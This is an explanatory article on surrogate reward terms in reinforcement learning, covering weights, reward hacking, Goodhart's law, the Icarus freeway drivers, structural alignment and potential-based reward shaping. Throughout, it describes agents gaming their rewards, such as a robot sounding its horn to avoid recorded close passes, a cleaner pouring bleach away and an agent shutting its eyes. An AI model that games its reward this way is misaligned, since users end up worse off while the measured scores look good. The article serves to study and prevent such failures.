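# Surrogate reward terms for safety and other user concerns, and their side effects

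## How a surrogate reward term works

A surrogate reward term is a measurable quantity that designers add to an autonomous agent's reward to represent something the user cares about but the agent cannot sense, usually safety. For example, a self-driving car has no sensor for danger, so its designers may penalise short times to impact with the vehicle ahead. Researchers were using such terms in a driving simulator in 2001, and developers now use them to train chatbots and agents built on language models. The terms often work as intended, but sometimes they have no effect, cause the agent to stop, or lead it to score well on the measured quantity in a way that leaves the user worse off.

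An agent, in this field, is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions without step-by-step human direction. Take the program that steers a wheeled robot around an office building with parcels. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, by which it picks an action in each situation: at this junction, with three people ahead, turn left. After every step the robot receives a number, the reward, and the total over a run (an hour of deliveries, say) is the return. For a run of T steps with rewards R1, R2 and so on, the return is

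G = R1 + R2 + … + RT

Luck affects the return from any single hour, so designers compare policies by their average return over many runs. Training involves trying actions and gradually shifting the policy toward those that led to higher returns. The return is the only thing that guides this shift. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a perfect training procedure is only as good as the metric it optimises.

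User utility is how good an outcome is by the user's own standards, whether or not anyone has written it down. In a few tasks, a designer can write it down exactly. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for any other. The player values the queen only as a means of winning, so the reward can omit it.

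Delivering parcels in an office building is harder, because the manager also wants nobody hurt or startled on the way. The robot has a barcode scanner and a range finder, neither of which can detect fright. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) treats this as a version of the principal-agent problem, the problem of getting someone with different interests to act on your behalf. Here the user and the machine also lack a common frame for describing the task, because the machine can perceive and do only a limited set of things. *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes a remedy in which designers give the agent "surrogate" features, which it can perceive and which stand in for some of the features that determine the human's utility.

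Designers settle for a partial measure of the true objective because nobody can use an exact one in practice. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that there is always some reward, expressed purely in the agent's own actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves long and complicated dependencies between early actions and late results.

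Leaving a concern out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, Amodei and colleagues expect it to knock the vase over for even a tiny gain in the task. The broken vase is an example of impact, a change the agent makes to its surroundings beyond what the task needs. Impact differs from a side effect of a surrogate term, which is an unwanted change in the agent's other behaviour caused by adding the term.

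The simplest way to add a term is to subtract it:

combined reward = task reward − w × surrogate

The number w is the weight. It works as a price, since it fixes how much of the task the agent will give up to bring the surrogate down by one unit. (A designer can also keep the concern out of the sum and cap it with a safety budget, a limit on how much measured harm a policy may incur.)

### A delivery robot

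Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each parcel and loses w points each time its range finder detects a person within a metre. It can spend an hour using the short, crowded corridor, taking the long, nearly empty detour, or staying parked.

| Option | Parcels | Close passes | Score per hour | w = 5 | w = 20 | w = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast corridor | 10 | 4 | 100 − 4w | 80 | 20 | −220 |
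| Detour | 7 | 1 | 70 − w | 65 | 50 | −10 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corridor yields three more parcels and three more close passes than the detour, so it gains 30 points and loses 3w. When w is below 10, the gain is larger, and the robot drives down the crowded corridor exactly as it would with no penalty. When w is between 10 and 70, the detour scores highest. Above w = 70, the penalty for a single close pass exceeds the reward for seven parcels, so every kind of driving scores below zero and the best policy is to stay parked.

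Which of these results is good depends on the manager's preferences. If she would give up two parcels to prevent one close pass, each pass is as bad for her as losing 20 points, and her utility is 20 for the corridor, 50 for the detour and 0 for a parked robot. The designer does not need to know this figure exactly, because the robot has only a few, very different options, and any weight between 10 and 70 selects the detour. As a side effect of the term, the robot delivers three fewer parcels an hour, which she would accept.

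The table's figures are for a trained robot. A beginner taking the detour might manage 3 parcels and 10 close passes in an hour, for 30 − 10w points, so parking scores higher once w exceeds 3. A weight of 20, which suits the trained robot, can therefore lead the beginner to stay parked and get no practice. Knox and colleagues point out that whether a given collision penalty discourages crashes or discourages driving altogether depends on how good the current policy is.

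If the robot has a horn, it can sound it while driving down the fast corridor, and people scatter before the robot comes within a metre of them. The noise and confusion slow it slightly, so it earns an average of 95 points from deliveries in the hour, with no recorded passes. Its score is therefore 95 whatever the weight. This is higher than the score for the corridor without the horn when 100 − 4w is below 95, which means when w is above 1.25. At every weight from zero up, it is also higher than the scores for staying parked and for taking the detour, which can never score more than 70.

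The manager sees her colleagues flatten themselves against the walls and would rather have no robot. Raising the weight only widens the horn's lead over the detour, from 45 points at w = 20 to 85 at w = 60. With the horn available, no positive weight makes the robot choose the detour, so the designer has to change what the reward measures. If the robot sounds the horn twelve times an hour, a further penalty of 5 points per blast lowers the horn option's score at w = 20 to 35, and the detour wins with 50. But this penalty covers only the horn, and the robot might clear the corridor just as well by flashing its headlights or accelerating at people. Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can identify and penalise every possible disruption in advance.

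A designer who tested w = 20 on the first three options would have seen the agent choose the detour every time and had no reason to worry. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) attributes this kind of failure to situations the designer never considered. Designers write a reward for particular situations and check that it produces the right behaviour in those, but the agent later meets others. The paper proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind, and act cautiously elsewhere.

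### Four outcomes

Adding a surrogate term to the robot's reward can have four outcomes, all of which occur in real systems. The term has no effect when its weight is too small to change which policy scores best. It works when the agent gives up some of the task and the user is better off as a result. It stops the agent from acting when the penalty for every useful action exceeds the reward. Finally, the agent may find a policy that keeps the surrogate low while the problem it stands for gets worse.

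Some of these failures are easier to spot than others. Anyone comparing the logs before and after would notice an ignored term, because the behaviour is unchanged, or a stopped robot, because it delivers nothing. The horn is harder to spot because its logs show 95 points and no close passes, a better record than the detour's.

What happens with the horn is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward while doing badly by the user's utility. Knox and colleagues fairly object that the name blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. Two papers have tried to define the idea precisely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a true reward and its proxy, the written reward that stands in for it, hackable if optimising the proxy could lead to worse behaviour. It finds that a proxy has to meet demanding standards before it is safe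 to optimise. With the horn available, the robot's reward does not meet them, because switching from the detour to the horn raises the written score and lowers the manager's utility.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the one the designer would otherwise have used. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieves. This test is practical because it identifies cases where the designer would have done better to keep the old policy. It also covers more kinds of failure. If the robot used to alternate between the corridor and the detour, its average utility to the manager was 35, and a robot that parks at w = 80 has fallen to 0. The parked robot would therefore seem to be hacking its reward too, though nobody would say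 that it had cheated. The two failures need different remedies, since lowering the weight gets the parked robot moving again but does nothing about the horn.

The causes also differ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a taxonomy that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2022, which divides faulty proxies into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. In misweighting, the reward contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, as it does at w = 5 or w = 80. An ontological error replaces the quantity that matters with a different one, such as fright with distance. In a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area. For example, if the robot's range finder faced only forward, the robot would receive no penalty for reversing past people.

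### Outcomes and hints

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens because the measure tracked what people cared about under their old behaviour, and pressure to improve the measure changes that behaviour.

Amodei and colleagues illustrate Goodhart's law with a cleaning robot. Normally, a cleaner uses more bleach when it does more cleaning. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bottle down the drain.

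Some surrogate terms measure an outcome that the user cares about in itself, such as collisions or injuries. Others are behavioural hints, which reward a way of acting that usually goes with good outcomes, such as driving slowly or keeping close to the right-hand wall. Bleach consumption belongs to the second group, because it is a sign of cleaning but nobody wants it for its own sake. A hint can be sensible in general and wrong in a particular case, as when someone is sitting against the right-hand wall. Designers often add hints to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Knox and colleagues summarise the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and ask for a good reason for any exception.

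Outcome measures can also create competing incentives. A penalty for fuel use gives a car a reason to accelerate less, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues discuss this case. If the weights are right, the penalty for a crash far outweighs the penalty for fuel, and the fuel term has almost no effect on how often the car crashes. More generally, when an agent trades one true component of utility against another using the right weights, the total goes up, as it does when the delivery robot gives up three parcels to avoid three close passes. A hint doesn't guarantee this, because an agent can do more of the hinted behaviour while the total goes down.

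The boundary is blurred in practice, and the robot's surrogate is a borderline case. The manager cares about collisions and fright rather than about a robot being ninety centimetres away, but distance is a fairly close sign of both. Rewarding outcomes directly still leaves a measurement problem, because the agent's sensors have to register the outcome. Amodei and colleagues, for example, imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and so shuts its eyes.

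One class of hints is provably harmless, by a theorem on reward shaping that bears on the case of a simulated bicycle. For hints in general, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a slight one can be enough to produce the worst behaviour available. Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing and usually waits a long time before it can leave. It then enters a middle state, where it loses 1 point for each step it stays. One more move takes it to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states.

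If M is 100 and the wait lasts about 1,000 steps, going round the circuit earns roughly 0.1 points per step. Suppose the designer, hoping to encourage progress, writes a reward of M/20, or 5 points, for the middle state. An agent that stops there collects 5 points at every step, nearly fifty times what the full circuit now earns. The policy that maximises the written reward therefore never reaches the goal, and it loses a point of true reward at every step, which is the worst result any policy can get.

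The theorem covers only this small example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the agent can reach the valuable state only rarely but can return any number of times to a state that leads there and is worth little in itself. Van Roy describes a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers fitted a reward to people's choices between short stretches of play. People tend to choose the stretch that makes progress, so the fitted reward favored being up the ladder, and the policy trained on it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

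## The Icarus freeway drivers and the proof that reward can match user utility

Written rewards went wrong in the bleach and ladder examples, but Daniel Shapiro proved in a 2001 Stanford thesis that for any user and any agent, there is a reward that makes the agent choose whatever the user would prefer. The proof came out of work on Icarus, a programming language for learning agents whose main test problem was freeway driving.

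### Four drivers with the same skills

Shapiro and Langley (2002), in *Separating Skills from Preference*, trained four simulated drivers that differed only in their rewards. In the set-up Shapiro and Gervasio describe, several hundred cars circulate on a three-lane loop with no entrances or exits. An Icarus program controls one car, and the rest follow fixed rules. The program can sense its target speed, the presence and relative speed of the six cars around it, the distance to the cars ahead and behind, and whether a lane change is safe. It has six actions: speed up by two miles per hour, slow down by two, cruise, move left, move right, and make an emergency stop.

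The program is an ordered checklist that the car runs through from the top on every cycle. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes. If there is a slower car ahead in its lane, it may move left, move right, slow down or carry on as it is, but it may not speed up. If neither applies, the car returns to its target speed. Once at that speed, it reacts to faster cars coming up behind, and if there are none it cruises. Learning matters only where the checklist offers a choice, because the car then takes the option with the highest estimated future reward and improves these estimates with experience.

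| Driver | Reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Loses for any departure from target speed | Follows about as closely as the goldfish driver |
| Safe | Loses for a short time to impact, ahead or behind | Keeps the longest following distance and strays furthest from target speed |
| Goldfish | Loses for speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes | Keeps the shortest following distance and cuts off the fewest cars |
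| Reckless | Gains for near misses, loses for departures from target speed | Seeks out potential collisions |

Time to impact is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Since the safe driver's reward contains nothing else, it doesn't penalize driving slower or faster than the target speed, and the car changes speed whenever that helps it avoid a possible collision. For a passenger in a hurry, this is a side effect of the safety term.

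The goldfish driver is named for the imaginary fishbowl it carries as luggage. Its reward measures smoothness quite accurately but gives safety a weight of zero, and the driver tailgates. Shapiro and Gervasio explain this as a cruise-control effect, in which a driver that resists changing speed creeps up on the car in front.

The goldfish driver also made the fewest cut-offs, meaning lane changes in front of a faster car. This is surprising, because a cut-off shortens the time to impact from behind, and only the safe driver's reward penalises that. The goldfish driver's reward had no safety term, but the driver made few cut-offs because it avoided changing lanes. A designer who judged the four rewards by cut-offs alone would have picked the one that produces the worst tailgating.

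### What the program settled in advance

The reckless driver earns reward for near misses, but it can't rear-end another car because the first item on the checklist takes over when a collision is imminent and leaves only one action available. The reward affects behaviour only where the program allows a choice. Shapiro and Gervasio value this arrangement because they can write any reward they like without worrying that the agent will leave the range of legal behaviour.

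The protection is limited. In the simulator, the emergency brake instantly slows the car enough to avoid hitting the one in front, whereas real brakes need distance. The brake also doesn't protect against the car behind. The program let the goldfish driver tailgate because tailgating was legal.

The checklist also explains why the safe driver kept driving. It doesn't include parking, and the program returns the car to its target speed whenever the road ahead is clear, whatever the reward. Otherwise the car might have parked, like the delivery robot that did best by staying parked when the penalty for close passes was very high. The safe driver's reward is even more extreme because it includes nothing for getting anywhere. In effect, the designers wrote the task into the program, and the reward affected only how the car performed it.

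Restricting the choices also sped up learning. In a separate experiment, Shapiro and his colleagues gave two agents the same reward but let one of them take any feasible action in any situation. That agent had more than 20,000 combinations of situation and action to learn about, while the agent with the checklist had 24. The researchers expected the checklist to speed up learning but lower the final score. It sped up learning about a hundredfold, and the agent with the checklist was still ahead after 250,000 iterations. With unlimited training the unrestricted agent should at least catch up, since it can do everything the other can, but training is always limited. Andre and Russell, at Berkeley, developed another language that lets a programmer limit the policies a learner considers, for much the same reason.

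### Structural and functional alignment

The four drivers show that changing the reward changes the behaviour, but none of the rewards came from a particular user. Shapiro's thesis and a later paper by Shapiro and Schachter deal with how to derive a reward from what someone wants.

Let x stand for the features that the agent's reward depends on, y for the features that the user cares about, and a for the agent's action. The user's utility is U(y). Structural alignment is the condition that the agent can affect the user's utility only through x. In terms of expected values, once x is known, learning which action the agent took does not change the estimate of utility:

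E[U(y) | x, a] = E[U(y) | x]

The delivery robot's horn violates this condition. An hour with no close passes is good for the manager if the robot took the detour, but terrible if it blasted its horn to clear the corridor, so the number of close passes does not determine how good the hour was for the manager.

Functional alignment means that the agent always chooses the action the user prefers. Given structural alignment, the designer can achieve it by setting the reward for each perceived situation to the user's expected utility in that situation:

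R(x) = E[U(y) | x]

To see why this works, take any action a. It leads to various situations x with various probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of R(x) over them. By the choice of R, that equals the average of E[U(y) | x]. By structural alignment, it also equals the average of E[U(y) | x, a], which is simply the expected utility of taking action a:

E[R | a] = Σ P(x | a) E[U(y) | x] = Σ P(x | a) E[U(y) | x, a] = E[U | a]

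Each action's expected reward therefore equals its expected utility, so the same action maximizes both. The argument extends to a whole run if x describes the run and a is the agent's policy.

A structurally aligned measure is safe from Goodhart's law because its relation to utility stays the same whatever the agent does.

A designer can always meet this condition by letting x be the agent's complete record of its own actions and observations. Since x then includes the action, knowing the action adds no information, and the equation holds automatically. Amodei and colleagues rely on the same possibility when they remark that some reward on actions and observations always matches the true objective.

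The drawback is the number of assessments, because someone has to supply the user's expected utility for every value of x. If each of the six cars around the Icarus car can be absent, slower or faster, there are 729 combinations. If the distance ahead, the distance behind and the departure from target speed are also sorted into five bands each, and each neighbouring lane is either free or blocked, the car can perceive 364,500 situations. With six actions in each, the user would have to make about 2.2 million assessments, all for a single moment. A record of ten moments would raise the number to roughly 10^63.

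Good surrogates make the job manageable. If the user cares only about collisions, and the times to impact ahead and behind capture everything relevant to collisions, then dividing each measure into five bands leaves 25 combinations to ask about. The Icarus rewards were even simpler because each was a weighted sum of its features, so the safe driver needed only two weights. A weighted sum also assumes that a short gap behind is equally bad whatever is happening in front.

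Shapiro and Gervasio also planned a less laborious way to gather preferences. They imagined a self-driving limousine whose passenger calls out "Slow down!" or "Go around that guy!" when the car does something he dislikes. Each correction would raise the estimated value of the action he asked for and lower that of the action the car was taking, so the passenger would never have to assign numerical values himself. They predicted that corrections would become rarer with experience and then level off at a rate determined by the best policy the car could express within its legal skills. They reported no results from this planned experiment.

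Shapiro and Gervasio offer a "be all you can be" guarantee for an agent that meets both conditions. The agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the user knows this before the agent starts learning on the job. They argue that this guarantee should make people more willing to trust highly autonomous agents.

How well an aligned agent serves its user still depends on what the agent can do. A car with poor brakes can crash even if its reward matches the user's utility perfectly. The guarantee also applies to the policy that maximises the reward, and a learner with limited experience may learn a worse one. The Icarus agents, for instance, estimated future reward with linear functions, which may not fit the true values well.

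### A car that watches only the gap ahead

Structural alignment fails in the following example. Suppose a user cares only about collisions and rates each situation as the negative of its percentage chance of a collision. Her car's reward depends on the time to impact with whatever is ahead, which the car records as either "long" or "short". She rates "short" at −10 and, picturing an open road, rates "long" at −1.

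The car now comes up behind slower traffic, with a lorry close behind it travelling at the same speed. If the car carries on, the time to impact ahead stays short and the reward is −10. If it brakes hard, the time to impact ahead becomes long and the reward is −1, so it brakes. But suppose the lorry hits the car in three out of ten cases where the car brakes like this. The user's expected utility from braking is then −30, and she would have preferred the car to carry on.

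More careful ratings would not have helped. On a road with nothing behind, she wants the car to brake, so "long" must score higher than "short". With the lorry there, she wants it to carry on, so "long" must score lower. No pair of numbers does both. (Inverse reward design, mentioned earlier, would have the car treat her ratings as evidence about open roads and be cautious near lorries, but it would still have to notice the lorry.)

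The repair is to measure the time to impact behind as well:

| Time to impact ahead | Time to impact behind | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | −1 |
| Short | Long | −10 |
| Long | Short | −30 |
| Short | Short | −40 |

While the car and the lorry travel at the same speed, the gap between them isn't closing, so the time to impact from behind is long and carrying on scores −10. Hard braking makes the lorry close in quickly and scores −30. With nothing behind the car, braking scores −1 and carrying on scores −10. The car now does what the user wants in both cases, but this requires four assessments instead of two. Each further two-valued measure would double the number again.

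The Icarus safe driver's reward included the rear time-to-impact measure from the start, but a passenger with a goldfish bowl would still suffer from its hard stops, because neither the front nor the rear measure accounts for jolts. A designer can add a measure for each way the car affects the user, but has to think of each one first. Designers of more realistic systems have struggled with much more basic problems, judging by the near-universal flaws that Knox and colleagues found when they ran eight sanity checks on published self-driving rewards.

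The lorry driver is not the user, so the guarantee protects him only as far as the user cares about him or about damage to her car. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the principal-agent framework to argue that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Shapiro's theorem answers these questions for one user at a time.

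### When a reward omits something

The lorry example involves a single bad decision. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent keeps optimising a reward that leaves out part of what the user values.

In their model, the world has L attributes, and the user wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an increase in one attribute requires a decrease in another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The reward covers fewer than L attributes and rises whenever one of those rises. Both the reward and the user's utility are continuous. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the reward towards its maximum, or upward without limit if it has no maximum.

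The example is a system that recommends content on a website. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and her utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer writes a reward that is the sum of revenue and engagement only. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

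| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Written reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, trading diversity for revenue helps the user, because the site has plenty of diversity and hardly any revenue. Past the midpoint, each further gain in revenue lowers utility, but the reward keeps rising. Someone who checked the system halfway would find the user better off than before and might conclude that the reward was sound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the reward, and in each case utility eventually fell below its starting level.

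The first theorem is that if the process settles at a state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, so the process would not have settled.

An attribute that ends at its floor may harm the user only slightly. In the table, the user loses about 2 points out of 16. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete reward of the kind described drives utility below any chosen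 level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, and a better optimisation method does not prevent the loss.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition is met if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, if utility and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from the attributes, and if the resources needed for an extra unit of any attribute never drop below some positive minimum.

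This is consistent with Shapiro's result, because structural alignment rules out ways of affecting the user's utility that bypass the reward, such as running down an omitted attribute. The two results also allow different kinds of reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of a rewarded attribute always means more reward, while Shapiro's assessments can produce a reward that peaks and then declines. Suppose the website's designer rated each combination of revenue and engagement by its expected utility, and realised that high values of both leave nothing for diversity and well-being. She would give 20 to a site with 5 of each and only 14.1 to a site with 7.1 of each. A system with this reward, and no way to waste resources, would stop at 5 of each.

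But she would have to foresee how the system would raise revenue. *Goal Alignment* (2023) identifies this need for foresight as a source of misstated objectives, since users specify what they want based on mistaken expectations of how the agent will behave.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own remedies rely less on foresight. In one, the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in reward is a gain in utility. They concede that this is hard when there are many omitted attributes and most of them are unknown.

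Another approach is to revise the reward while the agent acts. At the start of the website example, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, against about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The designer rewards the two most sensitive attributes, lets the system make a small improvement, and checks the sensitivities again. She stops when all four attributes reach 5, where their sensitivities are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that each such step improves utility if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer revises the reward. They also assume that the functions are smooth, utility is concave, and resource use is convex.

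The assumption about waste matters a great deal because, if the agent might destroy a lot of diversity for very little revenue, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes in each round, and the agent holds the rest constant, the process converges to the best available state.

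Shapiro's user does all the work before deployment and then relies on the guarantee, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's user has to keep watching. A review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's view, as it defines value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents.

### Paying for one task among several

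Economists had already studied a version of this problem in which the agent is an employee. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even where employers have good measures of output. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that tests cover. Some teachers even cheated. In 1989, a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught one passing test answers to her geography students to improve her own rating.

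In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy measures of some of them. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. The measurement errors are normally distributed, the agent has constant risk aversion, and the employer is risk-neutral. Each additional unit of effort is harder on the agent and benefits the employer less than the one before.

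Suppose that a test measures basic skills perfectly, that nobody can measure thinking skills, and that the teacher spends some effort on each. The best bonus per unit of effort on basic skills is then

bonus = B1 − B2 × d

where B1 and B2 are the values of an extra unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, and d is the amount of effort on thinking skills that an extra unit on basic skills displaces. If B1 is 10, B2 is 8 and d is one half, the bonus should be 6, although basic skills are worth 10. If B2 is 20, the bonus should be zero. Above that, it should be negative, even though basic skills are valuable and the test is perfect. The two tasks can also support each other, so that work on one makes the other easier. Then d is negative, and the bonus should exceed 10.

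So a perfect measure of one task is not enough to justify a strong incentive for it, because the designer also has to know what the incentive displaces. Noise in the measure pushes the bonus closer to zero, because it exposes the agent to risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a starker result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to the homeowner without them. The builder cares how much total effort he makes but not how he divides it, and he will put in a certain amount without extra pay. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract pays no bonus for finishing on time. Any bonus would lead the builder to put all his effort into speed, making the job worthless. With a fixed wage, he has no reason to favour either task, so he is willing to divide his time as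 the homeowner asks. The result holds even if he doesn't mind risk.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this reasoning to artificial agents. A designer can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward the car for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer may need to reward speed less strongly than they could for an unreliable reward for cooperation to have much effect. In some cases, they would leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

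The fixed wage does not carry over to learning agents. It works for the builder because he will do a reasonable amount of work anyway, but an agent that receives the same reward whatever it does cannot learn to prefer one policy to another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to another difference, using the example of a vase in the box-moving robot's path. A person hired to carry boxes would walk around the vase even if her contract did not mention it, because she could expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gaps in her contract, but nothing equivalent fills the gaps in the robot's reward.

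Holmstrom and Milgrom's observation that an employer can replace incentives with constraints does carry over. They found that an employer should restrict an employee's outside activities most tightly when the employee's main work is hard to measure, since a bonus can't direct attention to that work. The Icarus checklist is such a constraint. Its designers removed the option of driving into the car in front, so they did not need a collision penalty large enough to outweigh the reckless driver's reward for near misses.

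## The simulated bicycle and the shaping theorem

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to learn how to balance a simulated bicycle while also learning how to ride it to a particular place. The Icarus drivers began with a program that already contained their task, but this agent had only rewards to learn from.

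*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing half of the problem, where the only feedback was a punishment each time the bicycle fell over. The agent could sense how far the bicycle was leaning, how the lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose one of nine actions, each combining a push on the handlebars (left, right or none) with a shift of its weight (left, right or none). In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Forty agents fell about 500 times each, on average, before they learned to stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

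Punishing falls works because a beginner falls constantly. A reward for reaching a distant goal gives much less feedback, since a beginner who falls every few metres almost never gets there by luck. A bonus for riding towards the goal, the usual form of reward shaping, provides feedback along the way. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the mathematics of shaping, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

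When the bicycle rides in a circle with a 20-metre radius and the goal is outside the circle, it gets 40 metres closer to the goal during half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other half. The agent received a bonus for getting closer and no penalty for moving away, so it could keep earning bonuses for as long as it stayed upright.

### Making the agent pay the bonus back

Suppose an agent can move between two places, Far and Near, and Near is closer to the goal. One designer gives the agent 1 point for moving from Far to Near. Another gives the same point but subtracts it when the agent returns to Far.

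| Move | Bonus for approach only | Bonus with repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Far to Near | 1 | 1 |
| Near to Far | 0 | −1 |
| One round trip | 1 | 0 |
| 100 round trips | 100 | 0 |

Whether an agent gains by going back and forth before reaching the goal depends on its other rewards. In Klassen's example, a bicycle starts at one end of a row of four places, with the goal just beyond the other end. Each move loses 1 point, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100, so riding straight there returns 97. If the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal except the last, the straight ride returns 106. But a round trip between neighbouring places now gains 3 points and loses 2, so the agent can always raise its return by making another one before it finishes. Ten round trips bring the return to 116, and a thousand bring it to 1,106. Subtracting 3 points for each move away from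 the goal solves the problem, because a round trip then loses 2 points, as it did under the original rewards.

The general version uses a potential, written Φ, which is a number the designer assigns to each state (the situation the agent is in), usually higher for states closer to success. It also allows for discounting. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount γ, a number slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is then

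bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a bonus of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over three steps:

(γΦ1 − Φ0) + γ(γΦ2 − Φ1) + γ²(γΦ3 − Φ2) = γ³Φ3 − Φ0

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the policy does not affect the starting state and that the last term approaches zero as the run gets longer. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

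The discount inside the formula makes the cancellation exact. Suppose γ is 0.9, Far has a potential of 0 and Near has a potential of 1. Moving to Near adds 0.9 to the reward. Moving back subtracts 1 one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.9 as measured from the start.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless. But Ng and colleagues proved that any added term without the potential form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer cannot be sure such a term is safe without knowing more about how the environment works. They traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses that lacked the potential form.

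A potential-based bonus does change how the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, adding the bonus has the same effect on learning as using the potential for the agent's initial estimates of future reward. The ideal potential for a state would be the best return available from it, and designers try to approximate that. For instance, in a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of moves remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A poor guess can slow the agent down, but enough experience will correct it, just as it would correct a poor initial estimate.

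### What this means for safety terms

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants fewer close passes and also wants the theorem's guarantee. The designer sets the potential to −20 when a person is within a metre of the robot and 0 otherwise. If we ignore the discount, the robot loses 20 points whenever it comes close to someone and gets them back as it moves away. An hour in the crowded corridor therefore still scores 100 and the detour 70, so the robot goes down the corridor. With an ordinary penalty of 20 points per close pass, the robot doesn't get the points back, so it takes the detour.

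The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the designer's original reward, whatever that reward omits. If the reward already penalises collisions heavily, a potential that falls as people get closer can help the robot learn sooner to avoid them. (Self-driving researchers also use shaping, though not always in the potential form.) But if the reward omits safety, a safety term is useful only if it changes which policy is best, and the guarantee doesn't cover terms that can do this.

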